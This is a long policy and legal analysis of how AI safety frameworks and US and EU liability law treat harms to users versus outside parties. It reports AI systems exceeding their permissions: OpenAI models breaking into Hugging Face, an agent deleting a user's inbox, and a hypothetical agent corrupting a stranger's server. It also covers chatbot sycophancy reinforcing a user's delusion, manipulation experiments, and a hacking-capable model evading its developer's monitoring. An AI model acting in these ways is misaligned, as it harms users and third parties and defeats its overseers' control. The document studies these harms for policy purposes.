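The EU's definition could cover more harms to users. It includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm doesn't have to come from a single incident. Millions of people becoming dependent on a chatbot could be a public health problem. However, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, singles out four risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. This list resembles those of the companies, whose frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's and California's rules, according to GovAI.

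NIST's draft covers only people who deliberately use models to cause harm. It therefore leaves out accidents, whether they harm an outside party, such as Hugging Face, or a user, such as someone whose agent deleted their inbox.

Anthropic's draft bill uses almost the same numbers as California. Politico obtained the confidential text in October, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the government could block only models that threaten harm on that scale. A company spokesperson said the draft included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". If a law like this requires the 50 deaths to come from one event, a chatbot that contributes to suicides will almost never reach the threshold, but a very popular one could reach it if deaths that happen months apart are counted together.

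### When the user is the one being manipulated

Manipulation fits the pattern least well, because its victim may be the person talking to the model. The companies also disagree about whether it belongs in a framework. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, saying that it didn't meet the company's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) found that safety experts were split over the April changes as a whole.

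Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that "could be misused to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. The word "misused" implies that someone does this on purpose. The targets could be outside parties, such as people who read propaganda that a campaign wrote with AI, or users, such as voters who chat with a bot on the campaign's website.

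Google DeepMind (2026) describes an experiment on whether AI manipulates the people who use it. Researchers measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups with it, called "explicit steering" and "non-explicit steering". Afterwards they measured attitudes again and tested whether people's behaviour had changed. The company wants to know how well a model can manipulate people and how readily it does so. The second question matters for users because a model that manipulates people without instructions to do so could harm them even if nobody is misusing it.

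OpenAI has since had to return to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior". The examples are influence operations, election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The framework has capability tiers for its other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them before.

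Neither company's definition clearly covers what Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate alleges. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT's agreeableness led him to believe that his mother wanted to kill him, but nobody misused the chatbot to do this and there was no strategy behind it. To cover such cases, a definition would have to drop the requirement that somebody intends the manipulation, and would need another way to exclude ordinary bad advice. It could include only systematic changes in belief that users would object to if they understood how the model had produced them.

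Such a definition would also remove the need to argue about consent. Users can agree to hear a one-sided case, for example when they want help preparing for a debate, but no one can knowingly agree to a deception while it is fooling them.

### Rules for individual answers

Consent matters much more in the rules that govern a model's replies. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, lists factors for Claude to consider. Claude should consider how likely a request is to lead to harm, given the plausible reasons for making it. It should also weigh how severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people would suffer, and how directly responsible Claude would be. The remaining factors are how much Claude's help would add to what is freely available, whether it would be giving step-by-step instructions, and whether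 the conversation shows any harmful intent.

The list also includes whether the risk falls only on people who have consented to it. For legal activities that endanger only the person asking, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh that person's welfare against their autonomy, and generally to favour autonomy.

Suppose an adult wrestler asks for a schedule to sweat off four kilograms of water before a weigh-in, and a coach then asks for the same schedule for a 14-year-old on the school team. Neither example comes from Anthropic, and the answers below are only one reasonable way to apply the list.

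| Consideration | Adult wrestler | Coach of a 14-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of harm | Moderate | Moderate or higher |
| Severity and reversibility | Can be fatal | Can be fatal |
| People affected | One | One |
| What the model adds | Little, since many websites explain it | Little |
| Level of detail | Step-by-step instructions | Step-by-step instructions |
| Directness | The wrestler carries out the plan | The coach and the child carry it out |
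| Harmful intent | None | None |
| Does the risk fall only on people who have consented? | Yes | No, since a child can't validly accept it |

The two columns are almost the same until the last row. Claude could reasonably help the adult while explaining the warning signs of dangerous dehydration. It should refuse to write the schedule for the child and should instead suggest a higher weight class. The coach is the user and the child is an outside party, so the answer here depends mainly on who would be harmed.

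If the adult adds that he is hiding his weight loss from his doctor and can't bear to look at himself, his consent counts for much less. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models to encourage or enable self-harm, so a model would have to decide from his messages alone whether he was an athlete taking a risk or a person with an eating disorder. If it decided wrongly, it might lecture a healthy athlete or give a sick man a plan for making himself worse.

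Consent also stops mattering above a certain level of danger, since no user's consent could justify an epidemic. OpenAI's ban on instructions for biological weapons applies whatever the user wants, as the first section explained, and Anthropic has a similar absolute rule.

### Why the thresholds ignore consent

That absolute rule helps explain why the frameworks hardly distinguish between users and outside parties. They cover only the largest harms, and one person can't consent on behalf of thousands. If every harm in a framework involved mass death among strangers, classifying the harms by victim would put them all in the same category.

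Timing is another reason. When a model answers the wrestler, the conversation has already shown what he wants and perhaps how old he is. OpenAI chooses a threshold for biology years before anyone sends a request, and the same threshold has to apply to students, vaccine researchers and terrorists. At that stage the company can assess how much a model would help a typical novice, but not whether a particular novice has accepted the risk.

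The two kinds of document also lead to different decisions. A threshold determines whether OpenAI may release a model and what protections it needs, which affects every user. A rule for answers can treat two people differently, so it makes sense to address consent there.

But these reasons don't justify leaving users out of the frameworks entirely. A developer can predict before release that a companion chatbot will attract lonely teenagers, just as it can predict that a hacking model will attract criminals. And if a model's rules fail in the same way for millions of people, the problem is in the whole model, and the developer can't fix it one answer at a time.

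### Adding a column to OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's framework partly reflects the distinction between advice and action. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of the three domains needs strong security against theft. In biology and cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. Cybersecurity is the only domain where the "High" threshold also requires safeguards against a misaligned model during large-scale internal use. A model that gives excellent advice about viruses still needs a person to do the laboratory work, but OpenAI explains that a model good at hacking might get around the company's own restrictions and monitoring if it could also act for long periods without direction.

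This table adds two columns to OpenAI's "High" thresholds, one for who would be harmed and one for how the model contributes. The last row is not in OpenAI's framework.

| Capability | Who would suffer | How the model contributes | Protection that OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons | Outside parties | Advice, which a person carries out | Security; safeguards against misuse |
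| Automating cyber operations | Outside parties, and possibly OpenAI | Action on other people's systems | Security; safeguards against misuse; safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use |
| Giving every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a good mid-career assistant | Nobody directly | Work on OpenAI's own systems | Security |
| Reinforcing users' delusions or dependence | Users, and sometimes people they attack | Conversation | None in this framework |

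Adding the columns wouldn't change the first three rows. OpenAI would still test the same skills, and the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity would still be reasonable. The columns would mainly draw attention to the missing fourth row and make OpenAI explain its absence.

If OpenAI did add that row, it couldn't just copy the safeguards from the others. One of its protections against malicious users is to give access only to people it trusts, which can keep a dangerous model away from a terrorist. But a trustworthy customer is as likely as anyone else to become dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI would also have to monitor for different signs, such as a user who stops sleeping or writes about hidden enemies. Closing that user's account could make a crisis worse, so it might be better to interrupt the conversation or suggest a person to call.

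The row would also need its own measure of severity. Harm to users tends to come gradually, so OpenAI could count it over a year instead of looking for a single disaster. OpenAI might set the threshold much lower than thousands of deaths, because it runs the service and can correct problems quickly.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach is an example of a company taking the outward-acting distinction seriously. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger barriers between OpenAI's research systems and the internet. Before the breach, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and test in which a model used tools. For models at least as capable as one called Sol, it now monitors all tests and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involve tools. For Astra, it monitors any use with tools. Automated investigators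 look for unauthorised access, data theft and destructive behaviour, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying.

These rules depend on how capable the model is and whether it can act, so a chemistry test with tools gets the same monitoring as a hacking test with tools. This is an advantage over a list of domains, because a model working on a harmless subject could still break into somebody's network. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors, which is a good reason not to apply it to models that cannot act. The rules protect outside parties from accidents during development but do not address dangerous advice.

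### The case for keeping domain lists

A domain list gives evaluators something to test. OpenAI's biology tests follow the five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release. Experts in the field wrote questions on topics such as fixing a failed laboratory procedure, and OpenAI also checks whether a model can use tools to order materials online. An evaluator told only to test for "harm to outside parties" would have no specific task to start with, and would soon divide the work into domains again, such as biology, hacking and fraud.

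Governments also organise expertise by subject. OpenAI treats nuclear weapons as an area for further research because much of the knowledge is classified, so outsiders can't fully study the danger. It plans to work with American national security officials who know about nuclear material. A heading such as "capabilities that endanger strangers" would not help OpenAI find the right office.

Harm to users is often difficult to measure, even after it has happened. The worldwide suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, so about 90,000 of a chatbot's billion users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on them. The 4,000 additional deaths in the earlier example would raise that total by about 4%, a change that a company could easily miss or attribute to something else. By contrast, testers can clearly establish in an afternoon whether a model can exploit a software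 flaw. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable is therefore practical, but it also steers attention towards dangers that are easy to test, which may partly explain the neglect of users.

Stable headings also let outsiders compare one version of a policy with the next, and to some extent one company with another. According to its current policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic changed its policy five times between February and July 2026, and at least two of the updates revised or clarified a threshold. The versions can still be compared because their subjects stayed much the same. Outsiders would lose these comparisons if each developer replaced its domains with its own judgment about who was likely to be harmed.

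These are good reasons to keep the domains, but the frameworks could also state who would be harmed. The World Health Organization rated individual and community risk side by side within a list of microbes. A developer could do the same by adding a few words to each threshold, without changing the tests that virologists and hackers run. Someone would have to design a new test only if the added wording revealed a serious risk to users that no existing test covered.

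## What can users and outside parties recover in law?

People harmed by an AI model usually have to sue if they want compensation. In the United States, users and outside parties can both sue an AI company, but only users have a contract with it. The contract can give users extra rights, though companies write these contracts and mostly use them to limit what they owe.

### A user's claim

Suppose a freelance designer pays $20 a month for an AI agent, and it deletes $30,000 worth of her work. She could sue for breach of contract. American sales law automatically adds a warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, but it is unclear whether a subscription to an AI service counts as a sale of goods. The company can also disclaim the warranty, typically by offering the service "as is". Many software contracts also cap what the company will pay, often at a year's fees. Under such a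 cap, she would recover at most $240, or 0.8% of her loss.

Courts are less willing to enforce such terms when a user is physically hurt. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every state, courts presume that a clause excluding damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unfair. They make no such presumption about commercial losses, so the cap is a bigger problem for the designer than for a family suing over a death.

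The contract may also require private arbitration of disputes and bar users from class actions. The bar on class actions matters most for small losses, such as $5 lost through bad tax advice, because few users would arbitrate such a claim alone.

The designer could also sue in tort, but the company would probably blame her. In most states, a court that finds her 30% at fault would cut her damages by 30%. The company might also argue that she assumed the risk, meaning that she understood the danger and chose to face it. That argument would be strong if the agent had already deleted one of her folders and she had then given it access to the rest, but much weaker if she had only seen a notice that AI can make mistakes.

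Users have had some early success arguing that a chatbot is a product, which lets them use product liability law. In *Garcia*, the case over a 14-year-old's suicide, the judge let a product liability claim against the chatbot's developer go ahead, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. But one trial judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts.

### An outside party's claim

An outside party hasn't signed a contract with the company, so the company can't rely on a liability cap or an arbitration clause against them. But the outside party has to prove several things that a user can prove more easily.

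An outside party who sues an AI company for negligence must show, among other things, that the company owed them a duty of care. People generally have to take reasonable care when their own actions could physically injure others, but they usually don't have to protect a stranger from somebody else's crime. In one exception, *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The family of someone killed by a chatbot user could argue that the AI company had a similar duty, at least if the user had described the plan to the chatbot. The company might reply that a therapist listens to every patient, whereas most chatbot conversations are never read by an employee.

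The outside party must also show that the company caused the harm, even though another person may have committed the final act. A court can treat a user's deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, but is less likely to do so if the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. A developer that never tested whether its model would help build a bomb couldn't easily claim that a bombing was unforeseeable. Proving which model the criminal used may be harder. For example, a pensioner who sent money to a scammer using a cloned voice probably doesn't know which company's software produced the voice.

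| | User | Outside party |
|---|---|---|
| **Contract** | Some warranties, but also disclaimers, caps and arbitration | None |
| **Duty of care** | Usually easy to show for physical injury | Harder to show if another person committed the harmful act |
| **Causation** | The user often has the chat history | The records usually belong to the user or the company |
| **Financial loss** | Possible in contract, up to any cap | Often excluded |
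| **Main defences** | The user was careless or accepted the risk | Somebody else was responsible |

### How product liability came to cover bystanders

In the nineteenth century, someone injured by a defective product could usually sue only the person who had sold it to them. New York's highest court largely ended that rule in negligence cases in 1916, when it let a driver sue Buick although he had bought his car from a dealer. In 1963 California's Supreme Court made manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. Two years later the American Law Institute, whose legal summaries judges often follow, endorsed strict liability to a "user or consumer" but took no position on bystanders.

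In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's Supreme Court held that bystanders injured by a defective product can claim strict liability, just as its users can. Sandra Elmore was driving a nearly new Rambler when it went out of control and hit an oncoming car. There was evidence that a defect had caused its drive shaft to come loose. The people in the other car could claim strict liability even though they had never bought or used a Rambler. Most other states came to the same view.

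The court's reasoning was close to the economic argument. It said that buyers can inspect a car and choose a reputable manufacturer, while bystanders can do neither, so if anything bystanders deserve more protection. But it gave them the same protection as buyers.

"Strict" liability in this area is also milder than the kind Weil proposes. The manufacturer's care is no defence, but the victim still has to prove that the product was defective. If the complaint is about the design, many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which is close to proving that the manufacturer was careless. This test is hard to apply to an AI model because even its developer may not know what change would have stopped it from misbehaving without making it less useful.

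### Why financial loss is different

A person who loses money but suffers no injury or property damage often can't recover the loss in tort. Lawyers call this the economic loss rule, and it covers two different situations.

The first is a product that disappoints its buyer or damages only itself. In *East River* (1986), the US Supreme Court refused to let companies that had chartered ships sue in tort over turbines that had damaged only themselves. It reasoned that businesses can cover this kind of loss by contract, paying more for a better warranty or paying less and accepting the risk. That reasoning makes some sense for the freelance designer, though she had no real chance to negotiate her terms.

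The other situation involves strangers, who had no chance to protect themselves by contract. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses sued the gas company for the income they lost when customers moved away. California's Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims in 2019 because the leak hadn't injured the owners or damaged their property. The court worried that if it allowed such claims, it would have no sensible place to limit liability. If a bakery could sue, for example, its flour supplier could too, and then the supplier's landlord.

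An economic argument also supports this, because sales lost by one business often go to another. Suppose an AI agent disables a payment company for a day and 10,000 shops each lose $500 in sales, or $5 million in total. If four-fifths of those sales are made elsewhere or the next day, society has lost about $1 million. Making the developer pay the full $5 million would be too much, but if it paid nothing, it would have no reason to consider the shops.

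The rule is harder to justify for fraud. A pensioner who sends her savings to a deepfake of her grandson has lost only money. She can sue the fraudster if he can be found, because the rule generally doesn't protect people who lie deliberately. But it would be an obstacle to a negligence claim against the company that made the voice generator. Since deepfake scams are among the most familiar harms to outsiders in the incident databases, the rule could exclude a large part of the harm AI does to them.

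### When an agent acts unprompted

If an AI agent breaks into a business's computers, the business might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The Act allows suits by victims who have lost at least $5,000 in a year, but only if someone accessed a computer intentionally. It also expressly rules out suits over the negligent design of software.

An appeals court has recently made it harder to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against the makers of AI agents. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user, and Amazon sued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that a district judge sided with Amazon in March because Amazon hadn't authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had allowed. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states,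 reversed that ruling. It held that the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Amazon was just as unlikely to win under California's own hacking law.

The decision is narrow, and Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* quotes the judges as saying they weren't deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, or what would happen if a company had more control over its agent. But on similar facts an outside party would have to pursue the user, who may have little money and may not have known what the agent was doing. Techdirt worries that websites will now threaten users with lawsuits. If the agent broke in without the user's knowledge, the user could reply that they never intended to access anything, leaving nobody liable under the Act.

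OpenAI was in a weaker position than Perplexity when its models broke into Hugging Face, because the agent was not acting for a customer. Techdirt compares the break-in with the Morris worm of 1988, which spread across the early internet and led to its author's conviction. But Robert Morris released the worm on purpose, while nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, so Techdirt expects intent to remain an obstacle.

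These doubts matter more because the White House has made liability a large part of its AI policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On October 9, 2026, the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. But Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found legal experts unsure whether existing law is strong enough. Few precedents establish how careful developers must be, or how to divide responsibility when a developer and a user have both shaped what a model does.

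Weil told Bloomberg that agents might do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Other lawyers are less worried. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Stanford paper's argument that an agent's autonomy shouldn't by itself leave a gap in responsibility. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that tort law can adapt to new situations, though he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

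The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A court can find a developer negligent without proof that anyone intended the harm, so a careless developer can't escape liability just by blaming its agent. Negligence law still doesn't help victims when nobody was careless, as in Weil's identity theft example. Product liability will help them only if they can prove a defect.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would let people sue over harmful AI in federal court. Its sponsors, Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, had mainly users in mind. Durbin previewed the bill at a hearing where three parents testified about children harmed by chatbots, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) objects that the bill's findings treat chatbot companies' responsibility as established,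 although no court had yet ruled on it.

The text would also protect outside parties by making a developer strictly liable for a defect that makes its product unreasonably dangerous, even if the claimant had no "contractual relationship with the developer". The definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", which would apparently remove much of the economic loss rule for these claims. A pensioner who lost money to a scam that used a cloned voice could then sue the developer of the voice-cloning tool, though she would still have to prove that a defect in the tool caused her loss.

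Another provision would help users more by prohibiting terms and conditions that waive their rights or unreasonably limit a company's liability. It would probably make the designer's $240 cap unenforceable. Children and people who can't understand their legal rights because of mental illness would have longer to sue.

Some of the details work poorly for outside parties. A developer wouldn't have to warn about a danger that is "open and obvious to the user". Anyone who clones a voice knows it could fool people, but that knowledge doesn't protect the people who are fooled.

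The bill also defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system for their "own personal or commercial use", which includes most users. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place. Read literally, this provision could make a person at home pay for defects in a bankrupt company's chatbot, whereas Hay and Spier wanted the manufacturer to pay when the customer couldn't. The provision makes much more sense for a large business, which can check whether its supplier is insured.

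### Proposals for harm to third parties

Several newer proposals focus on agents that harm people outside the transaction. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy on hacking by AI agents would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. Stanciuc instead describes the test as whether the developer failed to put reasonable limits on its model's hacking skills, which would be much easier for a victim to prove. The bill would impose criminal as well as civil liability, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

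Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act goes further, since it would make developers responsible even when they took reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue, while Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the beneficiaries more broadly as "those harmed" by AI. The difference could decide whether an injured user has a claim. If the draft covers only third parties, courts will face the same question that Rhode Island's "non-user" bill raised about the hospital patient.

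The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Of the federal proposals, it is the closest to Weil's argument because it combines his two conditions, an outside victim and a result nobody intended. It would not seem to cover a chatbot that gives its user dangerous advice, or one that helps a terrorist at the terrorist's request.

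The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written model bills for state legislatures. One of them, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. "Any person suffering catastrophic harm" could sue, whether or not they had used the model. The bill's definition of catastrophic harm covers 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

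The ARCH Act could also matter for users, because it would count together all deaths that a single developer's models caused within a year. A chatbot that contributed to 100 suicides over twelve months could meet the threshold, although those deaths probably wouldn't count under OpenAI's framework. Users' losses from bad tax advice wouldn't count under the Act, however large the total, because they aren't damage to property.

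The threshold creates an odd incentive because, if courts valued each death at $10 million, a developer would owe nothing under the Act for 99 deaths and $1 billion for 100. Victims below the threshold could still sue under ordinary law, but they would have to prove negligence or a defect. The institute argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that victims of catastrophes should be spared this burden because they can't see the design and safety decisions made inside a laboratory, but neither can a family suing over a single death.

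The institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would help that family more. It would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. The bill largely keeps the state's existing rules on who may sue, so bystanders would have the same rights they have in product liability cases about cars. In most states, the economic loss rule would still apply.

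Other politicians want to protect developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* would shield a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer published its safety plans and didn't cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The Fulcrum describes a federal framework under which developers wouldn't be responsible when a "third party misuses their tools". The third party there is whoever misuses the AI, usually the user. In Trahan's draft the phrase refers to the victim, so a politician who promises to deal with "third parties" could mean either letting victims sue or shielding developers from liability when someone misuses their AI.

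Republicans don't all agree on AI developers' liability. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would expose developers to negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

None of the federal proposals was law in early December 2026. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

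| Proposal | Whom it would protect | What makes the developer liable | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Users and outside parties | Negligence, a defect or a broken promise | Introduced September 2025 and sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Victims of hacking by AI agents | Reckless design, or a lack of reasonable limits | Introduced by October 1, 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Third parties, and perhaps users | Harm by its agent, even if it was careful | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
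| SAFE AI Act | Third parties | Its model's unintended action | Discussion draft |
| ARCH Act | Anyone who suffers catastrophic harm | Causing the catastrophe | Model state bill, July 2026 |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Anyone whom state product law protects | A defect | Model state bill |
| Illinois SB3444 | Developers | Intent or recklessness, or failing to publish safety plans | Sent back to a Senate committee in May 2026 |

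### The European directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Each member country has to write it into national law. It replaces a 1985 directive that left people disputing whether software was a product. The new directive explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product.

Under the directive, any "natural person" (a human being, not a company) can claim compensation for damage from a defective product, whether they bought it, used it or were just nearby. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. It also excludes pure financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination, although national laws may cover these separately.

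Whether someone can claim under the directive therefore depends mainly on whether the harm is to private life or to business, not on whether the claimant is a user or an outside party. A teenager made ill by a chatbot and a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car can both claim, but a company whose server was destroyed by an AI agent can't, even if it had nothing to do with the agent.

Several provisions make up for the weaknesses in each victim's position. A company can't use its terms to exclude liability to a user. If its product was defective, it also can't reduce what it owes an outside party because someone else's act contributed to the damage. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if a defect seems likely but is too hard to prove because of technical complexity. AI developers will probably often rely on the defence that nobody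 could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which is available unless the country concerned has removed it.

Chatbots' advice is a harder case. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that the wrong information didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise doesn't treat information as a product. A chatbot is software, which is a product, but its output is largely information. When a user follows a chatbot's advice and becomes ill, European courts will have to decide whether to treat the harm as caused by defective software or by wrong information.

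### One damaged server

Suppose a florist tells an AI agent to find cheaper hosting for her website. The agent breaks into a server owned by a small hosting company she has no connection to, apparently to compare its speed, and corrupts the built-in software that the server needs to start. The company spends $20,000 to replace the server and $50,000 to restore the data, and loses $30,000 in profit during the outage. Its clients lose $40,000 in sales because their websites are down.

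Under current American law, the hosting company would probably lose a federal hacking claim, because neither the florist nor the developer meant to enter its server. It could sue the developer for negligence or for selling a defective product. The table assumes the company can prove one of these claims, which would be the hardest part of a real case.

| Loss | Current US law | AI LEAD Act | EU directive |
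|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, $20,000 | Yes | Counts as harm, but a company may be unable to sue | No |
| Data, $50,000 | Disputed, because courts disagree about whether data is property | The same | No |
| The company's lost profit, $30,000 | Probably, since it follows from the damage to the machine | The same | No |
| Clients' lost sales, $40,000 | Probably not | Counts as harm, and clients who are individuals could sue | No |

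The AI LEAD Act may not let companies sue, because its section on who may sue lists only attorneys general, "an individual" and "a class of individuals". In 2012 the US Supreme Court read "individual" in another law to mean only a human being. Elsewhere the bill defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation, and the heading of its main section refers to harm to a "business or consumer". The omission therefore looks like a drafting mistake, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's official summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, has the same list.

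If the server had been in somebody's spare room and held family photographs, both the directive and the AI LEAD Act would have covered the machine and the data, and the owner could have sued. Current American law would have treated the photographs much as it treats the company's data. The hosting company and the owner of the photographs are both outside parties, so the economic argument gives no reason to treat them so differently. A company may find it easier to buy insurance, but insurance spreads the cost of the damage without making the developer more careful.

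### Where the law departs from the economics

In the server case, where the agent did $140,000 of damage, the rules about loss could determine whether the developer buys the $5,000 safeguard. In the earlier model, a company would buy it only if it expected to bear more than 62.5% of the harm. Suppose the developer were strictly liable, but only for the kinds of loss that courts recognise. If courts don't treat the data as property, the developer would pay $50,000, or 36% of the total, and wouldn't buy the safeguard. If they do, it would pay $100,000, or 71%, and would buy it. The decision is the same if most of the clients' lost sales went to other businesses, making society's loss smaller.

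American law fits the economic argument fairly well for physical injuries. Since *Elmore*, a pedestrian hit by a defective car has had the same claim against the manufacturer as the driver would have. The law fits poorly for financial harm, where strangers have the least protection even though they had no chance to bargain for more. Courts reasonably fear endless claims, but they could allow suits by the people an agent deals with or deceives directly and still reject the flour supplier's claim.

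The AI LEAD Act's focus on users departs less from the economic case for liability than it seems to. That case is weak only for customers who understand the risk, and a lonely teenager does not understand it. Shavell's analysis also supports the ban on waivers, because users who can't judge a chatbot's danger can't judge the value of their right to sue either.

Proposals that base liability on negligence or recklessness wouldn't make a careful developer pay for accidents that happen despite its care, so they wouldn't discourage deployments whose risks to strangers outweigh their benefits. The CLAIM Act could discourage such deployments. The ARCH Act could too, but only when the risk is of a catastrophe, where the damages are most likely to exceed what the developer can pay. Unlike Weil's proposal, the ARCH Act doesn't require developers to carry insurance.
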